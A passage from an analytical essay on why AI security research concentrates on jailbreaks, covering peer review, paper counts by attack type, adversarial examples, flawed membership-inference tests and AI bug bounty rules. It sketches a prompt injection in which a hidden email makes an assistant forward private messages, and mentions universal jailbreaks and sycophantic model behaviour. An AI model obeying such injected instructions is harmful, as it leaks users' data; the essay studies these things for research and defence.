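Minor variations would struggle to pass peer review if reviewers applied the criteria they describe. Soneji, Kokulu and colleagues (2022), in *Flawed, but like democracy we don't have a better system*, interviewed 21 people who had served on the committees of leading security conferences. Nineteen said they checked for novelty, but only nine mentioned correctness and three mentioned practicality. They named 16 criteria for judging a paper and 52 faults that could lead to rejection, including incremental work and testing under convenient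 conditions. Two thought reviewers might look for reasons to reject papers because the conferences are so competitive.

These interviews took place between November 2019 and March 2020, before chatbot jailbreaks became a popular subject. To judge novelty, some reviewers looked for a new method or attack, some looked for a new problem, and one considered how interesting the paper was. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (2025) found similar variety in reviews of 182 papers at ICLR 2025. One reviewer might therefore consider a jailbreak of a newly released model new, while another considers it a repeat of earlier work.

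A new finding is often not enough to get a paper accepted. *Reviewing at S&P 2026* is a committee member's account of handling 20 papers. Many revealed real, previously unknown vulnerabilities, but only two were accepted. Most of the others failed because they described findings without posing a clear research question or saying who the attacker was and what that person could do. One of the two accepted papers had the same weakness, but the committee took it because the vulnerabilities it revealed were so serious. Many of these papers used AI to find vulnerabilities in other systems, so they are only indirect evidence of how reviewers treat papers about attacks on AI models.

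That committee rewarded severity, but some researchers think reviewers should mostly disregard it. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024), a paper about attacks on anonymised data, recommends that committees accept novel and interesting attacks even when the risk is low, because a harmless attack may inspire a dangerous one later. This is a reasonable way to find flaws before criminals do, but it also lets researchers earn full credit for attacks that threaten hardly anyone.

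Replication, which means repeating earlier work to check it, has a weaker position. USENIX invited replication papers for its 2026 security conference, but the call for 2027 lists "No Replication submissions" among the main changes. In the neighbouring field of software engineering, many respondents to a survey discussed in *On the Abolition of the "ICSE Paper"* (2026) said the focus on novelty marginalizes replication. Discouraging replication probably hurts the study of slow failures more than the study of jailbreaks. To find out whether chatbots are becoming more sycophantic, someone has to repeat the same measurement on successive models, and the fifth round looks a lot like a replication. By contrast, a researcher who jailbreaks five models in succession can present each as a new target.

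NeurIPS has been more welcoming to unusual papers. In 2026 it let authors label their papers by type, including negative results. It tells reviewers that a negative result must be surprising and change how people approach an important question, but need not come with a remedy. An attack that defeats a popular defence could fit that description well, but a careful study that looked for a systemic failure and found none might not, unless most people had expected one. Under the general guidelines, however, original work need not introduce a new method, and fresh insight into existing methods is equally valuable, which should help measurement papers.

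A paper can be rejected for its scope before any reviewer considers its novelty. USENIX Security rejects papers with no clear application to the security or privacy of computing systems, and its machine-learning papers must also interest people who work on systems security. GPT-4o's flattery of users involved no attacker and leaked no data. A study of it might fit under the conference's heading for online harms, but the researchers would have to argue that it was relevant, which they would not have to do for a prompt injection.

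Review is also noisy. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS gave a sample of papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on 25.9% of the papers in 2014 and 23.0% in 2021, according to *The Review Lottery* (2026). Cortes and Lawrence attribute half the variation in the 2014 scores to the reviewers' subjective opinions in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Higher scores were correlated with more citations over the next seven years among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, but not among accepted papers, so the committee was better at spotting poor papers than good ones.

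This noise makes long projects even riskier, since a researcher who submits several short papers is more likely to draw friendly reviewers for at least one of them. Researchers can send a long study to another conference after a rejection, and several people interviewed by Soneji and colleagues complained that authors resubmit papers almost unchanged until they get lucky. But each attempt takes months, so the noise favors quick projects, whether or not they are jailbreaks.

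### From attacks in general to jailbreaks

Even if reviewers are easier on attack papers, they may not favour jailbreaks over other attacks. One success is enough to prove that data poisoning, prompt injection or membership inference is possible, just as it is for jailbreaks. Zhang labels papers only as attack or defence, so the argument fits a field full of poisoning attacks as well as one full of jailbreaks. The surge in membership inference papers suggests that new language models also drew researchers to other kinds of attack.

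None of these studies shows that reviewers accept jailbreak papers more readily than equally good papers on other attacks, so we can't infer a preference for jailbreaks from a lower bar for attacks. Jailbreak papers might still dominate even if reviewers treated every attack alike, because jailbreaks are easier to study, which is the tractability explanation. A jailbreaker needs only a chat window, while someone studying poisoning may have to train a model.

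ICLR could supply some of the missing evidence because it publishes reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. Researchers could compare acceptance rates for papers on jailbreaks, other attacks and measurements of systemic failure. Average scores would be a poor substitute because a six in one area may not mean the same as a six in another, as the title of *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) indicates. Acceptance rates would still exclude studies that researchers never started because they feared rejection.

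## What published AI attacks cover and what they leave out

Published papers are easy to count, but they omit abandoned projects and much of what companies find in-house. In AI security, more papers cover attacks than defences, and more cover jailbreaks than other attacks on language models. Across AI research as a whole, social bias gets about as many papers as security.

### Attack papers and defence papers

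Zhang counted the attack and defence papers cited in surveys. The main sample was 16 systematization of knowledge (SoK) papers, a type of survey that security conferences publish. Zhang labelled each cited work by hand as attack, defence or other, and removed duplicates. This left 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1.

Eleven of the 16 surveys cite more attacks than defences, but the balance varies widely. One survey, on attackers who can see only a model's answers, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. Another, on mathematical proofs that a model will withstand small changes to its input, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. The overall ratio therefore depends a good deal on which surveys Zhang included. Before duplicates are removed, the 16 bibliographies contain 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, a ratio of 1.40 to 1. Dropping the first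 of those two surveys lowers the ratio to 1.10, and dropping only the second raises it to 1.92.

Conferences differ even more than the overall figure suggests.

| Conference | Field | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE S&P | Security | 3.00 |
| NDSS | Security | 2.33 |
| ACM CCS | Security | 1.95 |
| ECCV | Computer vision | 17.00 |
| ICCV | Computer vision | 10.00 |
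| CVPR | Computer vision | 4.64 |
| ICLR | Machine learning | 0.95 |
| ICML | Machine learning | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | Machine learning | 0.82 |
| AAAI | General AI | 0.71 |

Security venues account for 189 attack papers and 90 defence papers, a ratio of 2.10 to 1. AI venues, including the vision conferences, account for 332 and 297, or 1.12 to 1. All four leading security conferences have more attack papers than defence papers, so one committee's taste can't be the reason. But authors choose where to submit, and if those with attack papers prefer security conferences, the venues would differ even if every committee applied the same standard.

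The numbers of attack and defence papers stayed close until about 2015. Attack papers began to outnumber defence papers in 2016, and the gap was widest in 2021. It appears to narrow after 2022, but Zhang attributes this to the method, because surveys take a long time to write and publish and so miss recent work.

Zhang also looked at 21 other surveys and could calculate a ratio of attack papers to defence papers for 15 of them. The average was 2.15 to 1, but averaging ratios exaggerates an imbalance. If one survey cites twice as many attacks as defences and another cites half as many, the average is 1.25, which looks like a lean towards attacks. Adding up the papers in the 15 surveys gives 627 attacks and 374 defences, or 1.68 to 1. The average also leaves out a survey of machine unlearning (removing the influence of particular data from a trained model), which cites 14 attack papers and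 68 defence papers. Including it lowers the combined ratio to 1.45 to 1.

Attack papers still outnumber defence papers after these adjustments, but three to two is probably a fairer summary than two to one. That ratio covers only the papers that survey authors chose to cite. Some of the labels are also debatable, because Zhang classified papers containing both an attack and a defence by whichever Zhang considered the main contribution.

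### Mapping the attacks first

Zhang accepts that a young field may need to study attacks first, since premature defences can be weak or give people false confidence. The surveys offer some support for this. One catalogued attacks on speech recognition, which established what a defence would have to cover. Researchers also needed earlier attacks to define what proofs of robustness should prove. Another survey found that some attacks that reconstruct private data from a model's updates were less threatening than earlier papers had suggested, so attack research can also correct overestimates of a threat.

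Zhang replies that the gap between the numbers of attack and defence papers widened as the field grew. This reply is weak, because if both numbers doubled, the gap would double too, even though the ratio stayed the same. The reply that researchers have already mapped some areas is stronger, although some of that mapping has to start again when companies release a new kind of product, such as an AI agent that can send email and run code.

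The balance between attack and defence is separate from the balance between jailbreaks and systemic failures, because security researchers could publish equal numbers of attacks and defences and still study only jailbreaks. One of the 16 SoK papers, a review of guardrails against jailbreaks, cites 35 attack papers and 58 defence papers. It shifts Zhang's count towards defence, but its subject is still jailbreaks. A study of how a chatbot's flattery affects people over a year contains neither an attack nor a defence.

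### Which attacks get published

The largest source of counts by attack type is *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026), a review by four employees of the security company Palo Alto Networks. They used a language model to extract every attack mentioned in 932 papers from 2023 to early 2026, then merged different names for the same technique.

| Type of attack | Papers that mention it | Distinct attacks |
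|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 712 | 1,350 |
| Prompt injection | 192 | 267 |
| Disclosure of private information | 55 | 84 |
| Service disruption | 49 | 103 |
| Interference with how the model picks its next word | 44 | 62 |

Jailbreaks appear in 76% of the papers and make up 72% of the distinct attacks in the table. The second figure is the better guide, because the first counts a paper that only mentions a jailbreak for comparison the same as a paper that introduces one. The count of distinct attacks depends on merging different names for the same attack. GCG, an automated method for finding jailbreaks, appeared under 29 names in 376 papers. Inconsistent names can make an old technique look new, which helps authors in a field that rewards novelty.

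The table leaves out poisoning and all other attacks on training, which Iyer and colleagues set aside, although their software still picked up 414 types. They also have no category for supply-chain attacks, in which someone tampers with a component that a developer downloads, such as a ready-made model. The 2025 paper *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* notes that researchers mostly try to secure models, whereas companies run models as parts of larger systems. This difference may explain such gaps.

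Another weakness of the sample is that it comes from a database of attack papers kept by Promptfoo, which has not published its criteria for including them. Iyer and colleagues checked the database against another survey and found that it contained only 8 of the survey's 26 relevant attack papers. If the database favours popular topics such as jailbreaks, it makes other attacks look rarer than they are. Iyer and colleagues mistakenly argue that this bias would mean the neglected topics are even more neglected than the counts suggest.

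Jailbreaks, which aim to get past a model's safety training, fell from 92% of distinct attacks in late 2023 to 74% in early 2026, while attacks that hijack a system or its tools rose from 5% to 16%. The number of distinct attacks grew in every category, but the other categories grew faster than jailbreaks.

Iyer and colleagues also examined six public benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing results. None covers service disruption, in which an attacker makes a model waste computing power. Yet one published attack made a model produce 46 times as many tokens, the pieces of text that providers charge for. Researchers can test a new jailbreak on HarmBench, a ready-made collection of 510 harmful behaviours, and get a score that others will recognise. To study service disruption, they first have to build a test, which means measuring delays and costs and deciding how much an attacker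 could spend.

Researchers may choose jailbreaks because they are easy to study, but career incentives may have helped make them easy. Benchmarks speed up jailbreak research, and people may have built them partly for the citations that a popular benchmark brings.

### Failures that involve no attacker

A database of attacks can't show how much work goes into other failures. In *LLLMs*, Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025) started with nearly 250,000 papers on AI and related subjects from 2022 to early 2025. They used a language model to select 14,648 papers whose abstracts discussed the limitations of language models in some depth, then used software to group these by topic.

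Social bias was the largest topic among the 12,261 preprints (16.8%), followed by security risks, including jailbreaks and backdoors (15.9%), and reasoning failures (10.9%). This ranking is fragile, because a second method of grouping the papers produced a different list with general trustworthiness first. Still, the amount of work on bias makes it hard to argue that researchers ignore failures that don't involve an attacker.

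Many papers on bias probably resemble jailbreak papers in that a small team can finish them quickly. In one example that Kostikova and colleagues quote, researchers asked language models to fill in the subject of sentences about having a mental health condition. The models predicted a female subject 32% of the time and a male one 19%. The researchers did not need a company's records or a year of observation to find this bias, even though it may be systemic.

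Fewer papers study what happens once people are using a product. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) draws on 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. The researchers used a language model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. Company research concentrated on training models to behave as intended and on testing them before release. Most work on ethics and bias came from the universities.

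In the study's best-known finding, only 4% of corporate papers and 6% of academic papers dealt with high-stakes areas of deployment, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These are shares of all the generative AI papers, not just the safety papers. Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a company with two of a paper's four authors got credit for half the paper. Counted this way, companies had 67 high-stakes papers out of 1,527, and universities had 217 out of 3,578.

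The sample came from a search of titles and abstracts for words such as "clinician", "misinformation" and "sycophancy". This method is crude, because it would miss a paper on people who fall in love with chatbots unless the paper used one of the listed words, but would include a paper on using a language model to read financial reports. Only 18% of the finance papers were about safety. The behavioural category, which covered sycophancy, persuasion and addictive features, contained about 16 academic papers and 6 corporate ones. The sample ends a few weeks before OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, so it can't show whether that episode led to more research.

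Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, along with a preoccupation with existential risk and outsiders' lack of access to usage data. Commercial incentives can't be the whole explanation, because university researchers don't sell chatbots and still devoted only 6% of their papers to these areas. Lack of access may matter more for them. Companies also publish on some subjects that could embarrass them. Relative to their total output, they published about twice as much as the universities on hallucinations and other errors of fact or code. Customers notice such errors, so companies have a commercial reason to study them.

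### Papers compared with incidents

If researchers mainly studied what does the most harm, their papers would roughly match the harms people report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) compared AI papers from four security conferences between 2020 and 2024 with entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. More than half of the papers dealt with poisoning, with altered inputs that fool a model, or with copying a model by querying it (model extraction).

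The 319 incidents involved 47 AI companies between 2011 and 2024. Model theft and altered inputs, which security researchers write about a great deal, accounted for less than 10% of them. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26%, system failures and limitations 25%, and misinformation 15%.

Part of this mismatch comes from how the two lists are compiled. Security conferences select papers on technical attacks. The incident database relies on journalists and the public, who notice a chatbot's false claim about a politician but are unlikely to hear that someone secretly copied a model. Piao and colleagues acknowledge that the database may exaggerate misinformation for this reason. Incident databases also tend to miss failures that are hard to notice, because a slow change in how a model treats its users may never produce an event to report.

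The database had grown to 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents by March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). But a simple count of incidents gives an insulting reply the same weight as a suicide, so even a complete list would be a poor guide to which failures deserve the most research.

AI companies also publish reports on people who misuse their models. Strauss and colleagues summarise an Anthropic report covering March 2025 that described fraudulent recruiters, malware developers, people collecting stolen passwords, and a network of social media bots run for political influence. Such reports include only misuse that the company detected and decided to disclose.

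Some of this misuse probably requires no jailbreak. According to *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025), reports from OpenAI and Google describe attackers using chatbots for ordinary help, such as debugging code or researching a victim. Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 questions a hacker might plausibly ask, including whether one could search part of the Linux operating system for passwords to online services. Leading models answered most of the questions, with moderate accuracy.

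Other published attacks have later been used outside research. In 2023, security researchers described how attackers could hide instructions for a model in websites and documents, and by 2026 people were doing so on live web pages. But the incidents and misuse reports contain little evidence that jailbreaks cause nearly three-quarters of the harm.

### The precedent of adversarial examples

Researchers have concentrated on one kind of attack before. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Given an image x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for an altered image x′ such that

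‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y

Here f is the model, ‖x′ − x‖ measures the size of the change, and ε is the largest change allowed. An attacker with access to the model's internals can compute gradients, which measure how a small change in each pixel would affect the model's output, and alter the pixels accordingly.

The problem suited academics because they could use public image collections, agree on a value of ε and compare success rates. The paper that introduced the idea appeared in 2013, and by early 2025 more than 18,000 others had cited it, according to Lukošiūtė and Swanda. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) describes almost exponential growth in publications over the first ten years, with only a tiny proportion of them dealing with real systems.

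Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that papers on defences had mostly studied toy games unrelated to any particular security concern. Real attackers can often ignore ε, the limit on how much an input may be changed. For example, somebody who wants to avoid facial recognition can wear a mask.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda know of no documented case in which an attacker harmed a working system with an adversarial example crafted using gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) explains why for intrusion detection systems, which monitor networks for hackers. Outsiders can't see the model's gradients or easily test inputs on it, but they can make simple random changes to inputs without doing either.

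Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, reviewed eight supposedly real-world attacks on machine learning, drawn mainly from a public list. They found that many involved no malice or no realistic goal. In one, researchers printed a pattern that hid the wearer of a hat from facial recognition, but a strange sticker on a hat is likely to attract attention. In another, researchers copied a translation service for a single pair of languages. Copying the whole service would have meant repeating the attack more than 5,000 times, so a thief could just as reasonably build a new one. The more serious cases include a tax theft and an attack in which researchers got malware past a commercial antivirus product by adding certain strings to it.

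Raff and colleagues also calculated when a defence is worth having. Suppose a model is right with probability A, a fraction p of its inputs are attacks, and every attack succeeds. A hardened model resists the attacks but loses z in accuracy. If all errors cost the same, hardening pays only when

z < A × p

If a model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of its inputs, a version hardened against those attacks has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using, even if it costs nothing extra to train. Few companies would therefore want the hardened version unless attacks were common or unusually damaging. That may explain why a large body of academic research had so little effect on practice.

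Defenders of this research reply that it prepares people for attacks that haven't happened yet. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop of experts from industry, universities and government. The participants agreed that most attacks had taken place in research settings, but they knew of some evidence that hackers had exploited real systems. They expected attacks to become more frequent as companies used AI more widely, especially where criminals could make money or governments could gain an advantage, and they wanted companies to start preparing. Records of attacks would also leave out any that went undetected.

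Gradient-based attacks on image classifiers have few known criminal uses, but the technique helped researchers expose weaknesses in language models ten years later. GCG, a jailbreak method, applies it to text. This later use alone would hardly justify 18,000 papers, but it is a reason to think the effort was not entirely wasted.

Researchers kept working on adversarial examples for a decade while real attackers mostly used other methods, which is evidence against the idea that researchers simply study the most dangerous flaws. The idea isn't ruled out, because some sincerely expected adversarial examples to become dangerous, for example in self-driving cars. But citations, convenient experiments and scientific curiosity all explain the enthusiasm at least as well. Jailbreaks may prove more dangerous in practice because, unlike adversarial examples, they can be used by anyone with a chat window.

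### Attacks that may not have worked

A large body of attack papers can contain less knowledge than its size suggests. Membership inference means trying to tell whether a model trained on a particular text. It matters to writers who suspect that a company used their books, among others. To test a method, researchers need some texts that the model trained on and some that it did not.

Companies rarely reveal their training data, so many researchers assembled these texts after the fact. They commonly used older documents as the training texts and documents from after the model's release as the others. The two groups then differ in date as well as in whether the model was trained on them. An article that mentions the 2024 Olympics as a past event can't have been in the training data of a model from 2023, and anyone can work that out without querying the model.

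In *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier to separate texts in a language model's training data from texts outside it, using only the words in each text and not the model itself. On six datasets that more than ten papers had used, the classifier often did better than the attacks those papers proposed. The attacks may have detected some memorised text, but the tests could not distinguish that from differences in vocabulary between the two groups.

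A few months earlier, *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) had warned against this kind of mismatch. It also gave reasons to expect weak results from a fair test. Developers train models on huge amounts of text and often use each text only once, which may leave little trace of it in the model. Much of the text outside the training data also closely resembles text inside it.

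A better test is to train a model further on a small dataset that researchers have split at random, so that the two groups differ only by chance. Meeus and colleagues also suggest using a method from statistics to compare texts from just before and just after the training data's cutoff date. The first option takes more work than collecting recent articles, and both might yield a less impressive result.

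Researchers clearly got credit for quick tests that did not establish what they appeared to. It is unclear why researchers used them. Some may have wanted to publish fast, and others may have had no access to the real training data. The flawed tests also affect the counts. The survey by Meeus and colleagues, one of Zhang's 16, contributes 43 attack papers and 8 defence papers, and some of those 43 attacks may hardly work.

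### From counts to motives

Counting papers is a flawed way to detect incentives because it measures researchers' output rather than the effort that incentives influence. Suppose researchers split their time equally between jailbreaks and systemic failures. With the illustrative numbers from the earlier worked example, 26 weeks of work would produce, on average, about ten jailbreak results or 0.4 systemic results. The literature would then contain 26 jailbreak studies for every systemic one, even though no researcher preferred jailbreaks. Differences in tractability alone could produce a larger imbalance than any in these counts.

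Bias is a leading topic in the wider literature but marginal at security conferences, whose calls for papers favour attacks on computing systems. The same bias is no harder for a security researcher to measure than for a linguist, so ease of measurement can't explain the difference. The rewards in each community might explain it, but so might who joins them, because people who care about discrimination may avoid security in the first place.

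The growing share of attacks on tools doesn't let us distinguish between the explanations either, because these attacks became easier to try, more dangerous and more novel to reviewers at about the same time, when companies connected their models to email and code.

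## What AI bug bounties pay for and what they exclude

Bug bounties make the money term, M, unusually easy to observe because companies announce how much they will pay and for which flaws. OpenAI and Google exclude ordinary jailbreaks from their public programs and pay mostly for attacks that make an AI product act against its own user. OpenAI and Anthropic do pay for universal jailbreaks, but through private programs that few people can join.

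The table compares the main programs, using terms OpenAI announced between March and November 2026, Google's terms from October 2025, and Anthropic's from spring 2026.

| Program | What earns money | Top award | Who can take part | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, leaks of company secrets, evasion of account controls | $7,500 | Anyone | Reproducible, with a clear fix; no jailbreaks |
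| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | Conventional software vulnerabilities | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Anyone | Higher pay for reports with reliable proof |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty Program | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge | $50,000 | Approved applicants | NDA |
| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Hijacked products, data theft, model theft | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Anyone | Clear harm to security or users; no jailbreaks or false answers |
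| Anthropic's jailbreak bounty | New universal jailbreaks that answer set biology questions | $35,000 | Approved applicants and invited researchers | NDA, relevant experience |

Quinn reports in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* that Microsoft has also extended its bounties to AI and to outside open-source code that affects its cloud services. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic gave researchers a concrete way to report jailbreaks in August 2026, which suggests that neither Microsoft nor Meta was paying for them.

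### Paying for hijacked agents

OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March, largely for flaws in agents, which are AI products that act on the user's behalf, for example by browsing the web or answering email. The program accepts problems that would not count as security vulnerabilities. Researchers can earn money by writing text that hijacks another person's agent and makes it leak private information or do something harmful. OpenAI also pays for getting an agent to carry out forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, for extracting proprietary information about a model's reasoning, and for finding a way around an account ban.

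The attack on an email assistant that Willison described would suit this program well if it worked on an OpenAI product. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* explains that OpenAI does not allow experiments on other people's accounts, so a researcher would create a test account. The researcher would then send that account an email with hidden instructions and ask the agent to summarise the inbox. If the agent forwarded private messages in at least half of the attempts, the researcher could submit the email, a recording and a suggested fix. The project might take a few days.

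The requirement that a prompt injection work at least half the time helps engineers check whether a repair worked. Language models give different answers to the same input, so an attack may fail after a repair just by chance. If an attack worked half the time before the repair, ten failed attempts in a row afterward are strong evidence that the repair worked, since they would occur by chance only about once in a thousand. If the attack worked 2% of the time, fifty failed attempts in a row would occur by chance 36% of the time.

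An attack can be dangerous without being reliable. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls OpenAI's 50% threshold far too high because one success can do substantial damage. This seems right for prompt injection, since attackers can send the same email to as many people as they like. If the agents of a thousand users read an injection that works 10% of the time, it would compromise about a hundred of those users. OpenAI may be more flexible in practice, because according to the essay, its detailed rules accept less reliable exploits if the impact is high and the researcher can show that the result was not a fluke.

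Google pays more for similar attacks. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the top award, $20,000, is for attacks that change a victim's account or data through a flagship product, such as Search or the Gemini app. The same attack on a less central product, such as AI Studio, earns up to $15,000, and so does stealing sensitive data from either kind of product. Google multiplies the base award for exceptional reports, to a maximum of $30,000 for one issue, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

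News reports differ on whether Google pays for prompt injection. SecurityWeek lists it as excluded, along with jailbreaks and alignment issues, while TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists it among the flaws that earn money. The reports probably differ because payment depends on what the injection does. Under Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered AI flaws before the current program, an injection qualified if the victim could not see it and it changed the victim's account. Getting a chatbot to say something false or forbidden in one's own session did not qualify. The current program also bases payment on what happens to the victim, so an injection that only changes the model's output would presumably earn nothing.

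These prices differ a good deal from academic researchers' priorities. Piao and colleagues found that model theft is one of the most common subjects of AI papers at security conferences, but Google pays at most $5,000 for it, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*. To qualify, a researcher has to extract complete and confidential model parameters. A researcher who shows how to build a rough copy of a model by querying it could publish the work but would not earn a bounty.

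The largest bounties are for conventional security flaws, such as one that lets a user read data without permission. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities* reported that OpenAI had raised its maximum for these from $20,000 to $100,000. In November 2026 OpenAI also raised the usual ranges, and Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the midpoints for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. An ordinary critical flaw in ChatGPT can now earn $30,000 before bonuses, and an exceptional one $100,000. Bonuses for loyalty and well-documented reports can bring the total to $172,000. OpenAI also plans short campaigns that pay extra to people who test newly launched features.

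That is about 23 times the $7,500 maximum that OpenAI announced for its safety program. The gap may be smaller in practice, because OpenAI's staff can move a report from one program to the other. Even so, someone who can find either kind of flaw has a strong financial reason to look for the ones in the software around the model.

### Private awards for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic has paid for universal jailbreaks for longer than OpenAI has. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* reports awards of up to $15,000 in August 2024, $25,000 in May 2025 and $35,000 by spring 2026. The August 2024 award was for jailbreaks that got a model to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The May 2025 round lasted about a week. The current award is for new techniques that get past Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's system for screening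 requests and responses, and get a model to answer a set of harmful biology questions.

OpenAI started its biology awards in 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to write a single prompt that got the model to answer ten biological and chemical safety questions. The first team to get all ten answered using several prompts would receive $10,000. Each attempt had to start from an empty chat and avoid triggering the moderation system. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the number of questions to five and kept the top award at $25,000. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned these occasional contests into a continuing program and doubled the top award to $50,000.

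These amounts are larger than the average of $1,090 that companies paid per flaw through HackerOne, a large bounty platform, in the year to June 2025. But in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 rounds, only the first success could earn the full award. If twenty equally skilled researchers entered such a round, and there was a 50% chance that one of them would succeed, each could expect to earn $625. That is poor pay for two weeks of work, so a sensible entrant would need another motive, such as curiosity or the hope of impressing OpenAI.

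Few people can enter, because both companies select participants by experience. The awards also cover narrow subjects, so the universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks would not qualify for OpenAI's biology program, however serious it was. Someone with no track record who finds a jailbreak is therefore unlikely to sell it to either company, and will probably benefit more from posting it on X.

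### The case against paying for ordinary jailbreaks

When OpenAI started its first bug bounty in 2023, it asked researchers to report problems with a model's behaviour on a separate, unpaid form. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes the company's explanation that such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". An engineer can fix a bug that lets users read each other's files by correcting the code. But if a model explains how to make a drug when the request comes as a poem, blocking that poem may not stop another one from working. A lasting repair may require retraining the model or building a better classifier, and either could make the model refuse harmless requests.

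Paying for each jailbreak could therefore become expensive without making the model much safer. At $250 each, the minimum in OpenAI's safety program, a hundred rewordings of one trick would cost $25,000. Rando complains that researchers already publish small changes that get an old attack past a patch, and a bounty on every jailbreak would pay people to produce more of them. Companies can limit these payouts. Google's older rules, for example, let it treat closely related reports as a single finding and pay once, though someone would still have to read every report.

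Google gives a different reason. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025), written by two of its security executives, directs people to the feedback function inside each product. A report sent that way includes the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. This is a good reason to collect reports through the product, but it does not explain why Google pays nothing for them, since it could ask researchers to use the feedback function first and then claim a reward.

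Many jailbreaks also do little harm. OpenAI won't pay for one that makes a model swear or repeat information that is easy to find with a search engine. Google's older rules excluded harmful uses of AI that were already possible with other tools. This distinction seems sensible, but it can be hard to make, as the disagreement between Anthropic and the US government over Claude Fable 5 showed.

Price may also affect what bounties cover. In *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), HackerOne chief executive Kara Sprague says companies have less reason to pay for routine software bugs now that automated tools can find them. Companies may also have little reason to pay for ordinary jailbreaks, which hobbyists were already finding and posting on social media for free in 2022.

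### Objections to the exclusion

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* objects that companies should at least pay for jailbreaks that release dangerous information, because a terrorist group needs only one successful attempt if the model is capable enough to help. The essay also argues that companies should say which reports they have accepted and rejected, and why, so that researchers don't waste time on flaws that won't earn a bounty.

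The private programs weaken OpenAI's original explanation. OpenAI will pay $50,000 for a universal jailbreak for biology, which is no more a discrete bug than any other jailbreak. The company may have to retrain a model or a classifier to stop it. OpenAI made the problem suitable for a bounty by defining success as getting the model to answer every question on a fixed list. It can check a claim quickly and knows in advance roughly how many awards it might have to pay. So a bounty seems to depend less on an easy repair than on a clear test and a limit on the number of winners.

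Google's older rules also covered abuse risks, which Google described as often inherent in a product's features. The remedy was usually to add protection rather than fix a fault. For example, an app might help people find which of their contacts use it, but without a limit on searches, a spammer could use the same feature to compile a huge list of users. Google offered up to $13,337 for problems of this type.

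Companies could reply that they already have more flaws than they can fix. HackerOne (2026) says its customers' backlog of valid, unresolved reports grew by 131% between 2024 and 2026, although they fixed critical flaws much faster than before. HackerOne sells services for clearing such backlogs, and few of its customers build leading AI models, but the problem is plausible. A security team that can't keep up with simple bugs is unlikely to want reports of flaws that might take months of retraining to fix.

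Companies have good reason to exclude trivial jailbreaks from their public programs, but excluding every jailbreak is harder to justify. A company could publish a set of test questions and pay anyone who got its model to answer them. Anthropic came close to this in May 2025, when it opened a public form for universal jailbreaks and supplied a biological weapons question as the test. It promised successful entrants a reply within seven days but did not explicitly offer them money. One reason for caution is that an open prize would encourage people the company could not identify to spend weeks extracting weapons information from a model.

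### How much companies have paid

Companies have paid small sums for AI flaws. Knowles (2025), in *AI vulnerability reports surge as hackbots reshape cyber risks*, reports that HackerOne's customers paid more than $2.1 million for them in the year to June 2025, about 2.6% of the $81 million paid for all flaws.

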